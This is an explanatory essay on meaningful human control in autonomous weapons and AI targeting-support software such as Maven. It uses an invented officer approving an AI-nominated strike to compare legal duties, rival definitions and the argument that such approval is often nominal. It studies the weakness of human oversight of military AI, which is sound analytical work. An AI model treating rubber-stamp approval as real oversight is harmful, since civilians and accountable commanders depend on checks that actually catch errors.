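# Meaningful human control and the nominal human in the loop in autonomous and decision-support weapons

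## How an attack is decided, and where the human stands

Armed forces now use software to find targets, recommend which to attack and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Meaningful human control is the standard that the people involved in such an attack must have real influence over it, though states and scholars define the standard in different ways. Governments and companies often say they meet any such standard because a human stays "in the loop", meaning that no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. Critics answer that the approval can be nominal, a required step whose outcome does not depend on whether the target is the right one.

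In an invented case, a captain in an operations centre is watching a digital map when a box opens on it. The box shows a lorry under some trees beside a farmhouse, the label "mobile rocket launcher", a confidence score of 0.90, an aerial image a few minutes old, and two buttons, Approve and Reject. Eleven more boxes are queued behind it. The lorry is a nomination, meaning a person, object or place that a system or an analyst proposes as a target, and the captain is the approver. She can see that the vehicle is a lorry, but she does not have the radio intercepts, older images and movement records that the software combined to produce the label, and she would not have time to go through them if she did. She presses Approve without having checked the evidence for the label.

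An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security outlet, describes this kind of review as a sanity check. The reviewer can usefully catch a target that looks plainly wrong, but cannot confirm that the reasoning behind the list was correct.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention in those tasks. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A person decides to launch the drone but does not choose which radar it attacks. As Anews explained in November 2026, the person operating such a weapon may not know which target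 it will strike, when or where.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a human then accepts or rejects. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir has since extended it to combine data from several sources and recommend combat moves, and commanders can use it with Anthropic's Claude model to generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station". Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations, already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

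A person using Harpy decides once, in advance, what kind of target to attack and where the weapon should search for it, while a person using Maven decides about one particular target based on what the software displays. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar describes this as the difference between executing and informing, and argues that informing can erode human judgment as much as executing can.

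The difference also determines which rules apply. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers only weapon systems. The captain's software only makes recommendations, so the directive doesn't apply to it. Members of the House Armed Services Committee want to extend the directive to mission planning in their version of the 2027 defence bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

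### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks once the weapon is active. If the operator leaves her desk, a weapon with a human on the loop will still carry out its attack, while one with a human in the loop will wait for approval.

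The Pentagon uses different terms for similar categories. Its semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, roughly match the human in the loop. Its operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can interrupt, are closest to the human on the loop. The first match is loose because an operator can select a whole group at once. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case in which an operator selects a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drone swarm sent to attack them arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack them one by one under the original selection.

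These labels describe how people run a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, a commander could move the human from in the loop to on the loop by changing procedure. Usage also varies. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes a US Navy flight manual under which F/A-18 pilots should stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch while monitoring it closely, which in the weapons debate would be closer to "on the loop".

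The US Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. When a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", the official was describing practice, which can change without a change in policy. The quote comes from *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV on targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes present systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The captain is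 hard to place in that scheme, because the software started the process by nominating the lorry, but she started the attack by consenting to it.

### The targeting cycle

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe each step in their targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60. Newer editions replaced it in 2024 and 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest public one, so details may have changed.

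The lorry would pass through the steps like this.

1. **Find.** A sensor detects something. Staff treat it as a potential target, keep watching it, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. This is where target-recognition software does its original job, since nobody can watch all the footage.
2. **Fix.** Analysts point more sensors at the lorry to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The step ends with a "positive identification", coordinates and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. Software helps to merge the data here, and the 2026 doctrine expects AI to compare reports from several platforms and so corroborate them.
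3. **Track.** Sensors stay on the lorry. If they lose it, the fix step starts again, and perhaps the find step too.
4. **Target.** Staff check that an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. They estimate damage to the surroundings, match a weapon to the target and put forward an option. Someone with the authority then approves the engagement. **This is the human signature**, and the captain's Approve button belongs here. Software has reached this step as well, because systems like Maven can recommend what to do about a target.
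5. **Engage.** The order goes to an aircraft or a battery. Those involved go on checking the target's identity before and during the attack. In an autonomous weapon, software selects the target and attacks it with no separate approval of that target.
6. **Assess.** Staff confirm whether the weapon hit and estimate the damage. They may recommend a second strike.

The captain's approval comes in step four, after the target has been identified in step two. The listed inputs to step four include a target already "identified, characterized, located, and prioritized". Much of her review concerns whether attacking *a launcher at these coordinates* would be lawful and useful. If the object there is a grain lorry, she can carry out that review properly and still approve the wrong attack. The identity check in step five gives a second chance to catch the mistake, though presumably a smaller one when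 the weapon is a missile flying to fixed coordinates than when a pilot is looking at the target.

The time available to decide on an attack varies widely. Deliberate targeting usually plans 72 to 96 hours ahead, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the current day's operations. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the two follow substantially the same steps but differ in timing. The person who holds authority also varies. The joint force commander approves planned air missions, and authority to engage then passes down to the crews. The "human in the loop" may therefore be a general who approves a plan days earlier or an officer who has a few minutes to decide.

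The time pressure also predates AI. The 2018 manual already allowed for a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" when the system that detects a target can also attack it. Air Force doctrine warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", which can happen in a headquarters that uses no machine learning.

### Opacity and the confidence score

Suppose the captain wants to know why the software labelled the lorry a launcher. With older decision-support software she might have found out, because people wrote its rules. A rule such as "Flag any heavy vehicle that stops within 500 metres of a known ammunition store" is crude, but she could read it and think of cases where it goes wrong. Newer systems, as Villar explains, derive their own rules from training data. Developers supply many examples, often correctly labelled, and a training procedure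 adjusts the model's internal numbers, commonly millions or more, until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting model contains no written definition of a launcher. Users, and often developers, cannot trace why such a system gave a particular output, a problem known as opacity. A language model attached to the system could write a rationale on request, but that text might not describe the computation that produced the label.

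Opacity and autonomy are separate properties. Not all autonomous weapons rely on AI. A radar-hunting drone, for example, can work from signal characteristics that an engineer specified. The captain's software is opaque even though it cannot fire anything.

A typical classifier computes a score such as the lorry's 0.90 from the image and its own internal numbers. The score reflects how strongly the image fits "launcher" compared with the other available labels, and it may not equal the probability that the lorry is a launcher. To read it as a probability, somebody must have checked that about nine in ten past nominations with scores near 0.90 were right. Statisticians call this match between scores and outcomes calibration, and a calibration check is valid only for conditions like those in which somebody made it.

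The share of flags that are correct depends on how common launchers are among the vehicles the software checks. In a hypothetical example, the software flags 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary lorries. Developers test it on 500 launchers and 500 lorries. It flags 450 launchers and 50 lorries, so nine flags in ten are correct. A brigade then uses it in a farming district where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers and the rest are lorries. It flags 9 launchers and 99 lorries, so only one flag in twelve is correct. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, and the captain's screen may not show that the flags have become less reliable.

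The error rates can change too. Snow, fresh camouflage or an unfamiliar farm machine may produce data unlike anything in the training set. A classifier with a fixed list of labels will still assign one of them, sometimes with a high score. Under Pentagon policy, before officials field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, they must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use of the system. It is less certain that AI projects in general get such monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets, and three of the officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects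 were at an early stage, so this is weak evidence about systems already in use.

### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, places three duties on attackers that matter here, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises in its casebook. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. *Proportionality* means that even when the target is lawful, the incidental harm to civilians may not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* means taking all feasible measures to spare civilians and civilian objects.

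A correct label would help the captain with distinction. She would still need to know whether a family is in the farmhouse, which bears on proportionality, and whether she could wait until the lorry drives off, which is a question of precautions. When the target is a person, even distinction is hard to judge from a label, because a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so. Deciding whether that is happening requires knowing the circumstances at that moment.

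The duty to verify is in Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects, that they do not have special protection (as medical units do), and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them. The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

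The duty covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the captain does not carry it alone. It extends only to what is "feasible", which states generally read as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. This leaves room to argue over how much checking a queue of twelve allows, and whether the queue had to be that long. Compliance depends on the captain's conduct, so she has complied if she makes every check open to her and the lorry turns out to be carrying grain. Even if the lorry was a launcher, she has breached the duty if she could have checked but pressed Approve without doing so.

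## Meaningful human control and its competing definitions

Article 57 requires the captain to make the checks that are feasible for her, but it sets no minimum for how much she must be able to check before her approval counts as control over the attack. Campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 to set such a minimum. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have since defined the phrase using conditions that are not always compatible.

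### From a British policy paper to the UN talks

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without asking a human, as "only a small technical step". It added that this would be legal if somebody could show that the system had assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British NGO Article 36, drew attention to the mismatch. The NGO shares its name with the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons.

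The NGO Article 36 objected that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon then does everything else alone. It used the word "meaningful" to stand for what the promise left out, and asked the British government to spell that out for individual attacks.

The phrase reached the UN within months, at a November 2013 meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The NGO Article 36 argued in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) that a person "in the loop" may still lack meaningful control. Its example was someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Human Rights Watch (2013) used the phrase at the same meeting,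 but it wanted control over "targeting and kill decisions", while Article 36 had written "individual attacks". The phrase was a major theme of the CCW's first talks on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for a Washington think tank. That month Article 36 (2014) asked states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement.

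The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit its "constructive ambiguity" and also the way it let delegates discuss how much control people should have over any weapon without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. The British defence ministry reserved that word for systems that understand higher-level intent, and no such weapon exists, while the Pentagon's definition is so broad that it arguably covers landmines.

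Opposing camps could also interpret the phrase differently. Many supporters of a ban liked it because they thought autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet the standard. Others, according to Horowitz and Scharre, saw it as a design principle for complying with existing law. Article 36 (2016) maintained that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate, not as its conclusion.

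Some states complained that the term was vague. The NGO Article 36 replied in its *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015) that states which promise to keep weapons under human control should be able to explain how they do it. That is a fair answer to a government that has made the promise, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether a particular weapon meets the standard. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), there was still "no agreement as to what meaningful human control actually means" five years after the first paper. In 2019 the CCW states endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think the consensus goes no further.

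### Control, judgment, authorisation, oversight and command

In the captain's case these words refer to different things, though people in this debate often use them interchangeably. Article 36, for example, once listed "appropriate" "human judgement" among the other names for its idea.

Authorisation is the permission that a procedure requires, and the captain gives it when she presses Approve, whatever she knows. Judgment is reasoning, such as weighing the value of destroying a launcher against the danger to a family in the farmhouse. She can do that carefully and still be relying on a false label, which is one reason the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is not a synonym for control. Oversight means watching a process with the power to step in, as a person on the loop does. Command is authority over subordinates and responsibility for what they do. A general can command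 the captain without knowing that the lorry exists. Some writers would make "meaningful human command" the standard instead of meaningful human control.

Control is a relation between a person and an outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a person controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order that meets two conditions:

- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
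- If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

On this definition, the captain controls whether the lorry is hit, at least if the missile is reliable, but not whether the attack destroys a launcher. If the lorry were carrying grain, the same order would destroy a grain lorry instead. Much of the disagreement about "meaningful" is over which of these outcomes a person has to control.

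### Definitions based on what the approver knows

The definitions are easier to compare if we change the captain's case. Her queue is now empty, and she has an hour and full authority to reject the nomination. Her only information is the box on the map, with its label, score and picture of a lorry. She does not know how often the software is wrong in this district, and she has nobody to ask. Most of the definitions were meant for autonomous weapons, and her software only makes recommendations, but their conditions can still be applied to her.

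Article 36 set three requirements in 2013 and allowed that there might be more:

- **Information.** The operator and the others responsible for planning need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
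- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

The captain takes a positive action, and her superiors can presumably hold her to account, but she doesn't meet the requirement for information. She has a score but doesn't know why the software picked out this lorry, which she needs to know. The extra hour doesn't help because she has nothing to examine.

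Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later developed the idea. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a human who presses a fire button on a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in a substantive sense. They then list four elements that strengthen control:

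- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The captain does badly on the first two elements. She can't query the software about its reasoning, which is what Roff and Moyes mean by transparency, and she knows little about the context. But the elements come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes regard how much is enough as a political question. Their second premise does not clearly settle her case either. She is alert and understands that her order will destroy a lorry, but she lacks a good reason to believe that the lorry is a launcher.

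Horowitz and Scharre began with weapons that armed forces already use, because they thought that states would reject any definition that ruled out uncontroversial ones. They arrived at three components:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
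- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had proper training, so that people have effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot decides entirely on information from sensors and processors, and a computer then guides the missile, yet they regard the pilot as clearly in control. If they are right, the fact that all the captain's information comes from a machine is not a sufficient objection to her approval. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation, and then judges whether the engagement is lawful. The captain in the test case does not meet the first two components because she has no comparable knowledge.

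She might pass if she knew the software's error rate in this district and had a briefing on who uses the roads and who lives in the farmhouse. But she wouldn't know why the software chose this lorry, so she would still fail Article 36's information requirement. The two definitions differ on whether a good track record can replace an explanation of the software's choice.

The error rate would have to come from realistic testing. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, specified testing "in a realistic operating environment" in its statement to the UN talks. The developers' trial in the farming-district example would not meet that condition.

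Horowitz and Scharre also allow people to rely on one another. A pilot may bomb a target that lawyers and staff have already approved, as long as this is not "blind trust", and each person answers for their own part. This fits the captain's case less well because software identified the launcher. An analyst who had made the identification would answer for it.

### Definitions based on the whole arrangement

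The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained in 2018 that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control (quoted in Kwik, 2022, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*). They built one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds, roughly, that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

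The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. One such reason is that soldiers must not attack civilian lorries. The arrangement tracks this reason if it would have held fire had the lorry been carrying grain. The captain would see the same box either way, so whether the condition holds depends on the classifier. The arrangement would clearly fail if she approved every flag in the farming district, where only one in twelve is correct, but it might pass with a classifier that almost never mistook a lorry for a launcher.

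The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The captain may not be that person, but the commander who introduced the software might be. An arrangement can therefore satisfy both conditions even if the approver contributes nothing. This makes the definition hard to use as a test of the human in the loop, but it is meant to assess the whole system. Kwik lists the definition's authors among those who object to making real-time involvement a strict legal requirement.

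Kwik, a lawyer, also looks beyond the person who presses the button. He surveyed statements by NGOs, states, international bodies and scholars from 2013 to 2021 and arranged their common elements in the order in which a commander would deal with them. His central figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. The five elements work like this:

1. **Awareness.** The Deployer learns how the system works, what the environment is like and how the two will interact.
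2. **Weaponeering.** The Deployer decides whether this weapon is suitable, and can refuse to use it.
3. **Context control.** The Deployer limits the targets, the area and the duration, and may keep a live link to an operator who can intervene.
4. **Prediction.** Awareness and limits together allow the Deployer to foresee the likely effects.
5. **Accountability.** The Deployer answers for the result, having known enough to foresee it and having chosen the weapon and its limits.

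If the captain is the Deployer, she fails Kwik's first step, awareness, which he uses to identify people who are formally in control but don't understand the system or the situation. If the Deployer is instead a colonel who has studied the software and restricted it to a valley with no civilian traffic, the captain is only an operator on the live link. The arrangement could then pass despite her ignorance, especially since Kwik allows tight limits to compensate for poor understanding. But several writers in his survey insist that such an operator must have the interface, information and time to make an informed decision.

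### A stricter default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents malfunctions from causing unlawful harm to civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions over life and death. How closely someone has to be involved to fill these roles depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They measure involvement on a five-level scale adapted from Noel Sharkey:

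1. A human selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the mission's goals, with no further human involvement.

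Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A lower level of human control is permissible only where states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. For example, supervision at level 4 might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, and approval at level 3 might be enough on the high seas or in a desert, where no civilians are present.

The captain is at level 3. Her target turned up that day and is next to a farmhouse, so none of the suggested exceptions seems to cover her, and she fails regardless of what she knows. The scale can give odd results. If the software showed her twelve nominations together and let her choose which to attack, she would arguably be at level 2 and within the default, even though she had no more evidence. Her case would still fail a separate requirement that designers enable operators to obtain the reasons for the machine's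 suggestion.

The table also covers a second version of the case, in which the captain knows from local trials that the software's flags are usually right.

| Definition | The captain has only the software's output | She also knows the flags are usually right here |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails, because she doesn't know why the software suggested this lorry | Fails for the same reason |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably fails, though there is no fixed threshold | Does better, but the threshold is still a political choice |
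| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails, because she can't judge whether the attack is lawful | Can pass if she also knows enough about the surroundings |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on the classifier and on whether somebody else understands the system | More likely to pass |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails, because no exception applies and she has no explanation | Fails for the same reasons |
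| Kwik | Fails if she is the Deployer, but may pass if an informed commander is | Can pass if she also understands the context and sets suitable limits |

The captain's authority and time are not enough on their own to meet any of these definitions. Where the arrangement does meet one, it is because of the classifier's accuracy, or because of what she or somebody else knows and the limits they have set.

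### Incompatible demands and an agreed floor

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the term risks being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and, at worst, could lead to flawed policy. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Changing the meaning of the phrase therefore changes which weapons fit that description, and could change the scope of a ban.

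Some definitions of meaningful human control contradict each other. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns on the issue, said commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have always used weapons that cannot be recalled after launch, and that armies have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult. They also pointed out that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without a person approving each target, and they count these systems as being under meaningful control. A treaty could not adopt both standards, because the committee's would prohibit weapons that Horowitz and Scharre's was designed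 to permit.

Kwik is more optimistic, arguing that the rival accounts form a coherent picture once they are sufficiently abstracted. This works for most of his elements, since sources that left one out rarely objected to it. But his method favours agreement, because he looks for what the sources share and sets their differences aside. It also fails to reconcile the sources on the live link, the requirement that humans take part in decisions in real time. Some writers hold that this is necessary and others deny it, and Kwik includes it with a caveat that it may not belong.

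There is a similar dispute about where in the chain of command humans must exercise control. Roff and Moyes require it at the tactical level, for each attack, and say that orders from a higher headquarters cannot meet the requirement. The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, when civilians may have moved into the area. On the Dutch view, the captain's ignorance might matter little if the planning was sound, while Roff and Moyes would require control at her decision or one close to it.

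One reply is that states can agree that some levels of human control are too low without agreeing on how much is enough. The law of war already contains open-ended standards, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, and armed forces apply them without a full definition. Article 36, Roff and Moyes, and Horowitz and Scharre disagree about much else, but all reject the idea that a person who presses a button when a light comes on is exercising meaningful control. Existing law could supply another part of the minimum standard, since no reading of meaningful human control could excuse an attacker from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

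Roff and Moyes think that legal compliance alone would be too weak a minimum standard, because the law's key terms can be interpreted broadly. If a state treated a week of strikes across a whole province as one "attack", a single approval could cover all of them. Article 36 tried to prevent this in 2013 by saying that one attack may include several target objects, but that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. A useful minimum standard would therefore have to limit what counts as one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would also let states proceed without a full definition, because any case they have not settled falls under the stricter rule. This would also make it harder to negotiate, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that major military powers have resisted a binding treaty.

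A minimum standard based on the example of the light would not settle the captain's case. A government could argue that she is above the minimum because she has a label, a score and a picture, not just a light. That argument is weak if her screen would look the same whether the label was right or wrong.

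## The argument that approval without verification is nominal

Since the captain would have approved a grain lorry too, someone who knew only that she had approved the attack would learn nothing about what this lorry was carrying. Critics of the human in the loop generalise from cases like hers, and their argument goes like this:

1. Approving attacks gives a person control over whether they hit the right targets only if her approval depends on whether each nomination is correct.
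2. It can depend on that only if she can check the nomination against evidence independent of the system that produced it.
3. Approvers often lack that evidence, or the time, skill or authority to use it.
4. So their approval is often nominal.

Nominal control is approval that a procedure requires but that does not depend on whether the nomination is correct. Even a conscientious officer can have only nominal control if she has nothing to check the label against. Nominal approval does not by itself make an attack unlawful, or even likely to be a mistake. If the software is right 99 times in 100, 99 in 100 of the attacks she approves will hit the right target, but the figure would be the same without her. If the argument is sound, a government cannot cite her approval as a reason to expect fewer mistakes.

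### Schwarz, Maoz and Villar

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, published a short version of the argument on an ICRC blog in 2018 as *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*. She expanded it in 2021 in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. Both versions describe cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on the person in the loop.

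The cognitive limits come from how people think when they work with computers. Schwarz follows Noel Sharkey, whose scale of human control Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted, in separating slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic kind people use by default. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The faster the system, the more its users rely on this kind of reasoning. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with one system might help, but frequent software updates can make that experience outdated.

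The epistemic limits concern what the operator can know. An operator usually knows something about a human commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and may therefore have grounds to question an order to attack, but she has no such knowledge of a classifier. Schwarz adds that a developer can label pictures of chairs fairly reliably, but would find it much harder to label enmity.

The temporal limits come from speed, which is much of the reason armed forces want these systems. Schwarz also thinks that software creates a sense of urgency when it recommends an action, but not when it only describes a scene. She quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that the power to change a machine's course is not enough if "we lack information on which to base consideration of such an action".

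Schwarz draws on the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but is more pessimistic. She doubts that operators of AI-supported weapons can act as moral agents at all, a stronger claim than that they fail to catch errors. She still considers meaningful human control a useful legal concept because it protects a minimum of human involvement.

In *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that nobody really understands the inner workings of these systems, so people oversee them without knowing how they reach their outputs. He calls the distance between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before an attack an "intention gap". Suppose the captain's software ranked the lorry first because destroying it would also block the road that ambulances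 use. Even if the label were correct, she wouldn't know what she was approving. Maoz wants more interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs.

However, the software's opacity alone does not show that the captain's approval is nominal. If she had her own drone over the farmhouse, she could confirm that the lorry was a launcher without knowing how the software worked. And even understanding the software completely would not help her if its radio intercepts were out of date and she had no way to find out.

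Villar bases her version of the argument on the law. She argues that software that builds target profiles picks out the features that best fit a pattern, which may not be the ones that matter legally. A vehicle's length and past stops might be good signs of a launcher but give no information about who is in the farmhouse. The operator receives a finished target without the circumstances that would give the data meaning, so her authorisation becomes a "nominal input". Villar makes an exception for tools that only present gathered information, because their users can still assess it themselves.

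That exception suggests that the problem is what the profile leaves out. If the captain could open the intercepts and older images behind the label, and had time to study them, a ready-made profile would not prevent her from making a legal assessment. The profile might still make her less inclined to try, but that is a psychological claim that needs experimental support.

### What approval has to depend on

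A defender of the captain could object to the first premise on the grounds that she controls more than whether the label is right. She might reject the nomination because of the family in the farmhouse, or because the battery is short of missiles. Those are real decisions, and they can depend on good evidence even when the label does not. Her control can therefore be nominal over the target's identity and real over proportionality, so anyone who calls it nominal should specify which they mean. In this argument, "nominal" refers to her control over identity.

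It is also hard to tell from a single decision whether approval depends on the facts. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed that the computerised warning was false. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night. To tell them apart, we would need to know how each responded to both true and false warnings.

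The same goes for the captain, so we need three quantities:

- *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects.
- *f* is the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review other systems' recommendations, calls correct rejections hits and mistaken ones false alarms. The share of wrong targets among those approved is then

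e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the number of wrong nominations approved, and the denominator is the total number approved. The table applies the formula to 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved | Right nominations approved | Share wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
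| Approves everything (d = f = 0) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| d = 90%, f = 5% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| d = 30%, f = 5% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| d = 20%, f = 20% | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| d = 5%, f = 20% | 95 | 720 | 11.7% |

Control is nominal in an exact sense when *d* = *f*, because (1 − *d*) and (1 − *f*) cancel and the formula reduces to *e*, the error rate before review. This holds for any *e*, whether the reviewer rejects nothing or nearly everything. Control can also be nominal by degrees, since a reviewer whose *d* is only slightly above *f* lowers the error rate only slightly. The reviewer in the last row raises the error rate, which could happen if mistaken nominations look more convincing than correct ones.

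A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of careful review. The reviewer with *d* = *f* = 20% rejects 200 nominations, while the one with *d* = 90% and *f* = 5% rejects only 135. The first reviewer reduces the number of wrong attacks from 100 to 80, but cancelling every fifth attack would have done the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem she requires before she rejects one. A commander who orders the captain to be more careful may change only the captain's criterion. The captain would then reject more of both flawed and sound nominations, and if her sensitivity is zero, *d* and *f* will rise together.

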